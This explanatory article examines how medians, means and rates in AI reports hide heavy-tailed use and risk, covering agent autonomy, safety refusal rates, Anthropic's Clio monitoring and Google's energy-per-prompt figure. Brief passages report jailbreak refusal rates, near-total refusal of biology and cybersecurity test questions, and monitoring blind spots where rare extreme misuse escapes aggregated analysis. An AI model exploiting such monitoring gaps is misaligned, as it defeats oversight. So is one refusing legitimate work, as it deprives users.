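# What medians and averages leave out of reports on AI use and risk

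## What do a median, a mean and a rate each say about AI use?

Companies that run AI systems and researchers who test them describe these systems to the public mostly through summary figures. Each figure reduces many separate events to a single value, such as the energy a typical prompt uses, the share of users who show signs of distress in a given week, or the percentage of dangerous requests a model refuses. The figure is usually a median, a mean or a rate, and each of these leaves out different information about the events.

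What a summary figure leaves out matters most when the events are very unequal, as they are in AI use. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), a study of request logs from a platform that hosts language models, found that most users send few requests and that most models get the majority of their traffic from relatively few users. A distribution is how often each value occurs, and its tail is the extreme end, which here means the heaviest users, the costliest requests, or the prompts most likely to make a model fail. Because so much of the traffic is in the tail, a figure that describes the ordinary user well may be a poor guide to the total or the worst cases.

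### One invented week

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, who send 7.39 million messages in one week. If the users are ranked by how many messages they send, the median is the value in the middle, with half of the users below it and half above. Here the median is 10 messages. The mean is the total number of messages divided by the number of users, so here it is about 74.

A percentile is the value that a given percentage of users fall below. Here the 90th percentile is 130 messages and the 99th is about 1,050. The top share is the part of the total that the highest-ranking users account for. The top 1%, a thousand people, send 37% of all messages, and the top 10% send 76%. The 50,000 users below the median together send a little over 2%.

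The median of 10 and the mean of 74 are both correct. The median is more useful to a designer who wants to know what an ordinary customer does, since 84% of these users send fewer messages than the mean. Someone buying computers for the service needs the mean, because multiplying it by the number of users gives the total number of messages. Using the median instead gives one million messages, less than a seventh of the actual total.

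The median is useful because it stays stable when a few values are extreme. An epidemiology course from the CDC, the US public health agency, uses five incubation periods for hepatitis A: 15, 22, 27, 30 and 31 days. Their mean is 25. Changing the last value to 131 raises the mean to 45, far above the other four values, but leaves the median at 27. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in its guide to data analysis that the median depends only on the ranks of the values. NIST also drew 10,000 random numbers from a distribution centred on zero with extremely long tails on both sides. The median was −0.016, but the mean was 3.70 because a handful of the numbers ran into the tens of thousands. NIST prefers the median for describing a typical value in data like these.

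All of these statistics also depend on the unit of analysis, which is the thing being counted, such as messages, conversations, users or accounts. The choice of unit greatly affects prevalence, the share of units in which something occurs in a stated period. If the invented chatbot gave 1,000 harmful answers during the week, the prevalence by message would be about 0.014%. The prevalence by user would be 1% if the answers went to 1,000 different people, or 0.02% if twenty people got fifty each.

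Published rates also depend on the unit counted. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* reports that one safeguard in Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, triggered in 0.03% of queries but in 0.1% of organizations. The stated period matters too. Prevalence, as the CDC course defines it, includes old cases as well as new ones, so adding up 52 weekly figures would count a person with a problem that lasted all year 52 times.

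### When the logarithm of use is bell-shaped

Use in the invented population is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This pattern arises when many independent factors multiply each other. The width of the curve, σ (sigma), determines how unequal use is across users, and here σ is 2.

Start at the median of 10 messages and go up by one σ. On a logarithmic scale that means multiplying by e², or 7.4, which leads to a user with 74 messages. Going down by one σ means dividing by 7.4, which leads to a user with 1.4 messages. The two users are equally common, but the heavier one adds 64 messages to the median and the lighter one takes away fewer than 9. That lopsidedness pulls the mean above the median, and the exact relation is

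mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

At σ = 2 the multiplier is exp(2), or 7.4 again. (The match with the single step is a coincidence of choosing 2.)

The top share comes from the Lorenz curve, which gives the part of the total held by the lightest fraction p of users. For a lognormal population, *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) gives it as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ). Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into the fraction lying below that position, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. For the lightest 99% of users, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326. Subtracting σ, which is 2 here, leaves 0.326, and Φ(0.326) is 0.628. So 99% of users hold 62.8% of the total, and the remaining 1% hold 37.2%. The formula doesn't include the median, so the shares would stay the same if every user doubled their messages.

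If only the heaviest 1% of users double their use, the total rises by 37% and the mean rises from 74 messages to 101. The median stays at 10. The 99th percentile stays at 1,050, because it marks where the top 1% begins and nobody has crossed that point. A company could publish the median and the 99th percentile every month without revealing the change. The top 1%'s share of messages would reveal it, rising from 37% to 54%, and so would the expected shortfall, which is the mean of the values beyond a chosen percentile.

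If the 50,000 lightest users instead doubled their messages and everyone else's use stayed the same, the median would rise by 41%, to 14 messages, but the mean would rise by only 2%.

### The Pareto case

Economists often describe wealth with a different curve, the Pareto distribution. In the form given in *Economic Networks* (2022), it has a minimum value, and the fraction of the population above any higher value t is (minimum/t)^α. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. At α = 1.5, doubling t cuts the number of people above it by a factor of 2.8, however large t is.

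The top share follows in a few steps. The richest fraction p of the population begins at the minimum times p^(−1/α). Above any starting point, the mean is that starting point times α/(α − 1), and the mean of the whole population is the minimum times the same factor. The factor cancels, and the share of the top p comes out as

p × p^(−1/α) = p^(1 − 1/α).

Newman derives the same result in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, but his exponent is larger by one because he applies it to the probability density. At α = 1.5, the top 1% hold 0.01^(1/3) of the total, or about 22%. If they double their use, the mean rises by about 22% and the median again does not change. Under the condition in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025), the 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of the people hold four fifths of the total, requires an α of about 1.16. The top 1% then hold more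 than half.

| Shape of use | Mean ÷ median | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1.6 | 39% | 9% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 3.1 | 59% | 20% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 7.4 | 76% | 37% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.5 | 22.8 | 89% | 57% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1.9 | 46% | 22% |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 4.0 | 73% | 53% |

The gap between mean and median shows that use is skewed, but it can't tell us how much of the total the heaviest users account for unless we also know the shape of the distribution. In the table, the lognormal case has a mean-to-median ratio of 7.4 and a top 1% share of 37%, while the 80/20 Pareto has a smaller ratio and a larger top 1% share.

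The two distributions differ more at the extreme. In the Pareto case with α = 1.5, the top 1% of the top 1% hold 22% of what the whole top 1% holds, and the pattern repeats at every level. In the lognormal case with σ = 2, the figure is about 12%, and inequality decreases further into the tail. When α is 1 or less, the Pareto mean is infinite. Any real sample still has a finite average, but Newman points out that this average is not a reliable guide to the next sample.

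Mathematicians call both curves heavy-tailed. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) defines a tail as heavy if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. For reading usage reports, it is more useful to call a tail heavy when extreme values are common enough to make up a large part of the total. A lognormal population with σ = 0.3 meets the mathematical definition, but its top 1% hold only about 2% of the total.

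The σ of 2 is an illustration, and some real logs are less unequal. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) counted how often an image-generation service used each of about 880 adapters, small add-ons that change an image model's style or subject. The median adapter was used 5 times, and the top 5% of adapters made up 53.5% of all 16,709 uses. The mean works out to about 19, which corresponds to a σ of roughly 1.6 if the counts are lognormal. A lognormal distribution with that σ would give the top 5% about 49% of uses, close to the actual 53.5%. The study also tested a strict power law, the family that includes the Pareto distribution, and the data did not support it. These counts are per adapter, though, and use per user could be more or less unequal.

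*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) covers 2,635 users of a hospital AI system that searches and summarizes patient records. The fifth of users with the most tasks per active day performed 59.0% of all tasks and used 61.9% of the recorded tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Both shares are well below the 88% that the top fifth would have at σ = 2, although ranking users by total tasks would give a somewhat higher share.

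The same study shows how medians can mislead in the other direction. The median number of tokens per task was 0.63 million for the heavy users and 0.39 million for everyone else, a difference of about 60%. But if the heavy users' 59.0% of tasks took 61.9% of the tokens, their mean task used only about 13% more tokens than the mean task of the others. This estimate is rough because some users have no token records. Some of the lighter users evidently ran tasks that used a very large number of tokens, and the medians don't reflect the size of those tasks.

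### How a summary hides a tail

A median does not show how large the extreme values are. Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini text prompt, for instance, would be the same if the most energy-intensive tenth of prompts used ten times as much energy.

Most figures in AI safety reports are rates rather than medians. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks on a set of jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreak tests use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Anthropic's July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5 gives the rates at which the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests and needlessly refused innocent ones. The company's September 2026 document on Mythos 5.1 reports one kind of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored.

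A rate is a kind of mean. If each message is scored 1 when it contains the problem and 0 when it does not, the mean of the scores is the prevalence. The median is 0 whenever fewer than half of the messages have the problem, whether the share is 0.01% or 49%, which is why reports don't publish it. The prevalence includes every case in the tail, so multiplying it by the number of messages gives the number of cases.

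A rate doesn't show where the cases fall, so it can hide a problem concentrated among a few users. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests on sensitive subjects to an older and less capable model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involve no such fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be correct, because test questions are not a sample of what customers ask. If such questions come up in only a small part of all sessions, a filter that blocks almost all of them barely changes the overall rate. A microbiologist can therefore learn almost nothing from the 95% figure about how often the filter will affect their own work.

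Ordinary means have the same weakness even when they measure severity as well as frequency. *SHARP* (2026), a method for scoring the social harms in models' answers, found that models with similar average risk differed clearly on the worst 5% of prompts.

A rate leaves out severity, because a grave case and a slight one each add one to the count. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), a paper on training models to limit their worst responses, uses a common measure of this kind. A classifier, itself an AI model, reads the responses to 700 harmful prompts and gives each a probability of being harmful. The headline score is the fraction of responses above 0.4, so a model's score would stay the same if all its bad responses moved from 0.41 to 0.99. The paper therefore also reports percentiles of the probabilities, up to the 99th. These are still only a proxy for severity, because a classifier can be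 quite certain that a response is mildly harmful.

### Heavy use and dangerous use

Decision theorists and insurers combine frequency and severity in a standard measure called expected harm. For a set of uses, it is the probability that each use leads to harm multiplied by the severity of that harm, summed over all the uses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) says safety tests should use a similar measure, one that connects how severe a behaviour is with how probable it is across the prompts a model receives. Its method raises a severity threshold step by step and estimates how often a model's responses exceed it.

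If each of the 7.39 million messages in the invented week had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a small harm of severity 1, the expected harm would be 739. That harm would be distributed in proportion to use, so the top 1% of users would bear 37% of it. A user at the 99th percentile would have a 10% chance of at least one harm that week, against 0.1% for the median user, although the rate per message would be the same for both.

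Three more people then start using the service to get help with something terrible. Each sends 10 messages, the median number, and each message has a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to a harm with a severity of 10,000. Their expected harm is 30 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 3,000. These 30 messages, out of more than seven million, account for 80% of the service's expected harm. In about three weeks out of four, none of them contributes to a severe harm, and a count of actual incidents would include only the small harms.

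The severity numbers are the weak part of this arithmetic, because someone has to decide how many leaked passwords equal a death, and there is no obvious way to do that. But the main point, that heavy use and dangerous use are different tails, doesn't depend on the exact weights. For energy the two tails coincide, because energy consumption rises with use. For misuse they may be unrelated. Hospital staff who run the most record searches are no more suspect for it, and a dangerous request can come from an account that is otherwise almost idle. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could plausibly grow with the hours a person spends on it, but a usage curve alone can't show whether it does.

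## How unequal is AI use, and what can usage logs show of the extremes?

OpenAI and Anthropic keep detailed records of how much each customer uses their products, but they publish only small parts of them. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that, among employees whose companies pay for ChatGPT, the employee at the 95th percentile sends six times as many messages as the median employee. If messages per employee are lognormal, σ is about 1.1 and the top 1% of employees send about 11% of all messages. Use at work would then be much less unequal than in the invented chatbot with a σ of 2, where the top 1% sent 37%. The sixfold figure comes from OpenAI, which earns more when its customers use more.

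Counting messages also understates the inequality, because one message can start a long job. OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals* reports that "frontier" firms used 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, up from twice as many in April 2025. The number of messages explained only 36% of the gap, and most of the rest came from longer and more complex requests.

The gap seems to have widened quickly in 2026. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks the company's business customers each month by output tokens per active user and compares the top 10% with firms between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The top group generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user in January and 8.3 times as many in June. In information and technology the ratio was 11.7. Typical firms grew too, by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 over the past year depending on the industry, so the middle of the ranking alone would show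 only moderate growth. These are again vendor figures, and OpenAI picks the top 10% afresh every month, so the ratio doesn't follow a fixed set of firms. Each firm is also ranked by a single average, which hides differences between its employees.

In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude subscriptions, which it estimated would apply to less than 5% of subscribers. The statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, also mentioned one user on a $200 plan who had consumed "tens of thousands" in model usage. If that means dollars in one month, it is at least a hundred times the fee. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*, many developers complained that the company was punishing more people for the actions of a few. The 5% figure counts the affected subscribers but doesn't measure how much they use. In a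 lognormal population, the top 5% could account for 26% of total usage (at a σ of 1) or 80% (at a σ of 2.5).

### Students, characters and automated accounts

Academic studies are smaller, but they report more of the distribution. *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024) covers 214 students who used a chatbot in their courses. Eighteen of them (8%) accounted for more than half of the use, about what a lognormal distribution with a σ of 1.4 would give. The three most active students in one course had 423, 414 and 262 messages, and the top three in another had 156, 122 and 49. With so few students, one or two people can noticeably change a course's average.

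Conversation lengths on Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters, are far more extreme. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) uses the platform's logs of 531,044 conversations from one day in October 2022. Half had ten or fewer messages, 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The researchers describe the tail with a power law whose density has an exponent of 1.8, which means a Pareto tail index α of 0.8 and an infinite theoretical mean. The two percentages suggest an α closer to 1.1, which would make the mean finite, though sample means would approach it very slowly. Because the sample mean was unreliable, the researchers redefined mean conversation length to cover only conversations of up to 100 messages. This measure is steadier for comparing chatbots, but changes among the longest conversations don't affect it.

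*A Year in LLM Serving* suggests that the heaviest accounts on an AI platform may be automated applications, or services that pass on other people's requests, rather than individual people. The platform it studied handled 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users in a year, a mean of about 19,400 each, although most users sent relatively few. The timing of requests supports this explanation, since roughly half of a user's repeat requests to the same model arrive within a tenth of a second of the previous one. One person may also spread traffic over several accounts to stay under a platform's limits, in which case counting accounts would make use look more equal than it is.

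Heavy use also doesn't always last. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, the fifth of hospital staff with the most tasks per active day were active on a median of 7 days, compared with 3 for everyone else. But 64 of these 527 people were active on only one day. The top users' share of activity in a single week therefore combines people who always use a system heavily with people who used it heavily on one day.

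Many outside researchers rely on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from people who received free access to a chatbot. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared it with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, grouping users by the number of days they were active. The most active Copilot users did more programming and professional writing, and less shopping, travel planning and small talk. WildChat users as a whole looked most like these heavy Copilot users, and the study found no clear differences between WildChat's own light and heavy users. The dataset is therefore poorly suited to studying how light and heavy users differ. It also isn't a good sample of heavy users in general, since Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes it as more casual and creative than Claude's own traffic.

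### The longest turns in Claude Code

An agent can work through many steps on one instruction, so the time it works before stopping is another measure of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports this time per turn for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

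The median turn length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The change seems to have been concentrated among the very longest turns, rather than being a general widening of the distribution. If turn lengths followed a lognormal curve with a median of 45 seconds, and σ increased just enough to move the 99.9th percentile from 25 to 45 minutes, the 95th percentile would rise by 37% and the 99th by 56%. Anthropic describes the lower percentiles as stable, which doesn't fit increases of that size. Even a report that included the 95th percentile would probably have missed most of the change.

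Anthropic attributes the stable median to the product's rapid growth. New users are less experienced and give the agent less freedom, so their arrival can hold the median down while established users attempt longer tasks. Other figures in the study support this. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without their approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, against 5% for people with around ten sessions, so they haven't simply stopped paying attention.

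Long turns may not account for most of the total running time, even though the tail has grown longer. If one turn in a thousand lasts 45 minutes, those turns add 2.7 seconds to the mean turn. Turns well beyond 45 minutes would add more, but the percentile doesn't show how much. The rise is better evidence of how much freedom some users give an agent than of how much work agents do in total. Anthropic uses it this way, to argue that existing models can handle more autonomy than most people allow them.

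### Noise, unusual users and idle time

Some readers rejected the measure. One commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, called it "disingenuous" to treat the extreme tail of usage as a sign of autonomy, and asked whether the figure measured capability or just how extreme users use Claude.

If a week contains a million turns, about a thousand lie beyond the 99.9th percentile, and random noise would typically change that count by only about 3%. The real uncertainty is larger because turns from the same person tend to be alike, but noise is still unlikely to cause a steady three-month rise in a seven-day average. The rise was also smooth across model releases, so a single new model does not explain it.

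Changes in the mix of users are harder to account for. After mid-January the 99.9th percentile declined somewhat, to about 42 minutes. Anthropic points out that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Growth alone can lower this percentile. Suppose newcomers double the number of turns and none of their turns are long. The old 99.8th percentile then becomes the new 99.9th, so on the lognormal curve above, the 99.9th percentile falls from 45 minutes to about 34, even though there are as many long turns as before. *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, an issue of the AI newsletter Latent Space, describes a rebound after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so the decline may have been brief.

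A second dataset has a similar distribution. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. It gives a median duration of 1 minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th of 94 minutes. The 99.9th percentile was fairly steady under Opus 4.6, but under Opus 4.7 it briefly rose above 150 minutes before settling near 90. The 94 minutes aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 45, because Jellyfish's data cover a different group of users and the durations include idle time.

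Idle time is a more serious problem than noise, because duration is a rough proxy for autonomy and its errors are probably largest in the tail. Jellyfish Research looked at a small sample of the longest runs and found one agent that had been running for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated software build to finish. Another was checking on something every ten minutes and producing no output. Neither shows much autonomy. But turns beyond the 99.9th percentile averaged about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to a codebase) as turns below the 90th, so many of them did produce work.

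The commenter is right that the 99.9th percentile describes unusual users. The median, not the 99.9th percentile, is a good measure of how much autonomy people normally give an agent. But anyone who wants to know what the least restricted agents are doing has to look at unusual users, because they run those agents.

### What a million tool calls leave out

Claude Code is one product, used mostly for programming. To cover more kinds of agents, Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. Claude classified the calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

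The company called these numbers reassuring but warned that "these averages can obscure deployments at the frontier". In this sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions, and 27% is about 270,000 calls with no apparent human involvement. The most worrying actions are those in both groups, but the percentages don't show whether that is none of the 8,000, all of them, or some number in between.

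The 73% is also an upper bound. When staff checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws.

Sampling by tool call gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. Suppose one agent makes 199 edits to a program and another makes a single payment. Only 0.5% of their tool calls are irreversible, but half of the agents have taken an irreversible action. Software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of the calls in Anthropic's sample, and the company notes that coding agents are overrepresented because they edit files repeatedly. The sample describes the volume of agent activity, so it doesn't directly estimate how many customers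 run an agent that takes irreversible actions.

Anthropic also can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it judges each action by itself. A project whose individual steps all look ordinary could therefore receive low risk scores throughout. *A Year in LLM Serving* tried to reconstruct sessions by comparing each request with the same user's ten previous unmatched requests to the same model, looking for one whose prompt and answer were together short enough to fit inside the new prompt. If several fit, it chose the closest in length. This works for ordinary conversations, where each new request includes the earlier messages, but it is still a guess from token counts. It would lose track of an agent that shortens its history or divides a job among several models.

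Claude also gave every tool call in the API study a risk score from 1 to 10. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and published each cluster's mean score. If 95 calls in a cluster score 1 and five score 10, the mean is 1.45, and the cluster looks harmless. The highest mean among the published examples was 6.0, for a cluster about software features that look ordinary but hide code for stealing access keys.

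Even that cluster may not consist of real attacks. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations, in which someone tests whether a model will steal data. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. Test traffic makes dangerous use look more common than it is, while averaging within clusters makes it look milder. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

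### How Clio groups conversations, and why rare uses disappear

Anthropic's staff don't read millions of conversations to produce studies like these. They use a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, described in 2024, and which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. For each conversation, the system records attributes called facets. Software counts simple ones, such as the number of turns, and a model writes a short summary for others, such as the topic.
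2. It converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a standard algorithm, k-means, groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
4. The system arranges thousands of small groups under broader headings.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, where they can see, for example, which groups have the most refusals.

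To protect privacy, the system instructs the model to leave private details out of both the summaries and the group descriptions. It discards every group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, a rule called the aggregation minimum, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains private details. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The grouping is also fairly accurate. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the system assigned 94% to the right broad category.

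The aggregation minimum protects people because a description of something only three customers do could identify them. It also removes the rarest uses by design. According to a footnote in Anthropic's autonomy study, tasks performed by only a small number of customers will not surface in the analysis. The minimum applies however dangerous a use is, so an unusually risky agent run by only three customers would not appear in the results.

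Sampling removes many rare uses even earlier. In the 2026 pilot that gave outside researchers access to this kind of data, each study drew about 250,000 conversations. A use that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear in such a sample two or three times on average, too few to meet almost any minimum. The system also combines some groups that are too small by themselves, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). A rare activity may therefore be counted in a category whose description fits something else.

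This part of the tail may become harder to see, because Anthropic plans to raise the minimums "substantially" after a privacy audit for the pilot. Testers at Imperial College London failed to identify any user, but they did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic also withheld some descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. The company advises researchers not to use the groups to measure how common a harm is, partly because two runs on the same data produce different groups. It recommends fixed categories instead, like those used for the 73% and the 0.8% in the autonomy study.

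These studies leave out some heavy use. The pilot excluded business and API customers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up on Claude Code, covers about 400,000 interactive sessions, in which each prompt led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. It excludes non-interactive use, such as agents that other programs start automatically, which it describes as "a substantial share of activity". The turn durations in the autonomy study also come only from interactive sessions. Neither study therefore measures agents that run unattended, which could plausibly have the longest runs.

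Anthropic can see more than it publishes. Tamkin and colleagues explain that for safety investigations, the company switches off the aggregation minimums and lets a small number of authorized staff trace results back to individual accounts. Through these investigations, the company has found networks of accounts producing spam and accounts reselling access to Claude. In both cases, the number of accounts differs from the number of people. But the method still depends on similarities between many conversations, and the researchers say it is not useful for finding rare patterns that could be very consequential, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

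## What does energy per median prompt leave out?

In August 2025 Google researchers reported that the median text prompt to Gemini Apps, the company's AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity in May of that year (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, 2025). A watt-hour is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. The researchers compare this to the energy used by watching television for less than nine seconds.

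*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline et al., 2026), a proposal from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, describes Google as the only developer of leading AI models that publishes energy per prompt in such detail. People still discuss Google's numbers more than a year after their release. In November 2026, *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) covered the company's figure for water per prompt, which researchers consider far too low because it omits the water that power plants use.

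The measurement itself is thorough. Google metered the machines that run Gemini instead of estimating their energy use from chip specifications. Of the 0.24 watt-hours, 0.14 went to the AI chips, 0.06 to the ordinary processors and memory that support them, 0.02 to machines kept idle in case demand surges, and 0.02 to cooling and other overhead. Counting only the active chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres would have given 0.10. Google chose the broader count even though it makes Gemini look worse, which is a reason to trust the figure.

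By definition, the figure excludes training, external networks, users' own devices, and prompts for images and video. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, adds that "Gemini Apps" doesn't cover the AI answers in Google Search or the models that Google sells to other companies. The effect of choosing the median is harder to see than these exclusions, and it extends to carbon and water because Google calculates both from the same median energy.

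### How Google finds the median prompt

The word "median" suggests that Google measured every prompt, ranked them all and picked the one in the middle. But the meters record the power of whole machines, and one machine can work on many prompts at once. Elsworth and colleagues therefore rank models instead of prompts:

1. For each model that serves Gemini Apps, they divide the energy it used over a day or longer by the number of prompts it served. This gives the model's mean energy per prompt.
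2. They rank the models from the lowest mean to the highest.
3. They go up the ranking, adding each model's share of prompts, until they reach 50%.
4. They report the mean of the model at which that happens.

So the 0.24 watt-hour figure is one model's mean energy per prompt. It doesn't show how energy use differs between prompts to that model, such as a one-line question and a request to summarize a long document.

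Suppose one model served every prompt, and 90% of the prompts used 0.1 watt-hours while the other 10% used 1.5. An ordinary median would be 0.1 watt-hours, but Google's method would give the mean, 0.24.

This makes Google's figure more sensitive than an ordinary median to some heavy prompts, but not all. If the heaviest tenth of prompts in this example used ten times as much energy, the ordinary median would stay at 0.1 and Google's figure would rise to 1.59. If a separate, more energy-intensive model served those heavy prompts, Google's figure would not change. How much the 0.24 reflects heavy prompts therefore depends on how Google assigns prompts to models.

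### A fivefold fall that saves 5%

A hypothetical assistant with three models illustrates how this affects trends. Model A uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt on average, model B uses 1 and model C uses 10.

| Shares of prompts (A, B, C) | Reported median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 1 Wh | 1.54 Wh |
| 55%, 35%, 10% | 0.2 Wh | 1.46 Wh |
| 55%, 25%, 20% | 0.2 Wh | 2.36 Wh |

In the first row, model A handles the 45% of prompts that use the least energy, so the median prompt goes to model B and the company reports 1 watt-hour. Then a tenth of all prompts move from B to A. Model A now handles 55%, so the median prompt goes to A and the company reports 0.2 watt-hours. The median has dropped by 80%, but the mean has dropped by only about 5%, from 1.54 to 1.46 watt-hours. Model C uses about two thirds of the electricity both before and after the change.

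The reported median jumps because it can take only as many values as there are models. If A's share had risen from 49% to 51% at B's expense, the median would still have fallen fivefold, while the mean would have fallen by about 1%. In the third row, C's share also doubles. The company could still announce a fivefold improvement over the first row, even though its electricity use per prompt has risen by half.

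Google reports a much larger fall. According to Elsworth and colleagues, its energy per median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies a starting figure of about 8 watt-hours. They attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and a factor of 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. The likely causes they list include better algorithms, Google's own chips, and smaller models, such as Gemini Flash, that larger models help to train.

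This statistic can fall because models become more efficient, which saves energy on every prompt they serve, or because the median prompt moves from a model that uses more energy to one that uses less, as in the example. The factor of 23 doesn't separate these two causes. There is no evidence that a shift like the one in the table produced Google's result, and the technical improvements in the paper would reduce energy use by any measure. But the 33-fold fall in the median doesn't establish a 33-fold fall in the mean, so readers can't use it to calculate how much electricity Google saved.

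Google could calculate the mean energy per prompt by dividing total energy by the total number of prompts. It already has the data, because the first step of its method requires the energy use and prompt count of every model. Publishing the mean for both dates would show how much it fell.

Even specialists can easily misread the statistic. Bistline and colleagues state in a caption that the energy used by a Gemini prompt fell 47-fold. In Google's paper, energy fell 33-fold, and emissions from electricity fell 47-fold, partly because the power was cleaner.

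### Google's total electricity use

Google's total electricity use rose while its energy per median prompt fell. Joshi's *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (2026) cites totals from the company's environmental report of 31 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 43 in 2025. Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* (2026) gives the increase as 37%, after 27% the year before.

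Joshi thinks generative AI is almost certainly responsible. That is plausible, but the total covers everything Google does, including search, video and cloud computing, so it doesn't show how much went to Gemini.

The increase of 12 terawatt-hours (12 trillion watt-hours) in total energy use equals 50 trillion prompts at the median of 0.24 watt-hours each. That would be about 137 billion extra prompts a day, or 17 for every person on Earth, so most of the increase must have come from something other than median text prompts. It could have come from training, other products, cloud customers or much heavier prompts, but the median doesn't show which.

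### Why Google prefers the median

Elsworth and colleagues wanted a figure that represents a typical user and stays comparable over time. They found that energy per prompt can be skewed and that the outliers change a lot from one period to another. Some outliers are prompts with many tokens. Others are prompts to models that run on underused machines, where the energy needed to keep the hardware on is divided among few prompts. The researchers argue that a mean would be too sensitive to these cases to describe a typical user's impact.

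The argument for using the median is strongest for underused machines. If most people abandon an old model, its energy per prompt can rise even if the remaining users change nothing. It would be odd to tell an ordinary user that their question had become more wasteful. But the old model still uses that electricity, so any total for the whole service has to include it.

Independent work supports the claim that an ordinary chat uses little energy. Oviedo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, modelled large, well-run data centres and estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. They found that some prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because those figures assumed conditions unlike a real service's. For example, tests on isolated hardware often process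 one request at a time, while a large service processes many together.

In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. More than 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots. An average household would have to send over 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%.

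Couch (2026), who measured much heavier use in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, agrees that chatbot users have little reason to worry about their electricity use. But he complains that public discussion centres on a "median query" that is nothing like his own work. He also objects that Google gives too little detail about the median prompt, such as its token count, which model answers it, and whether it includes web searches.

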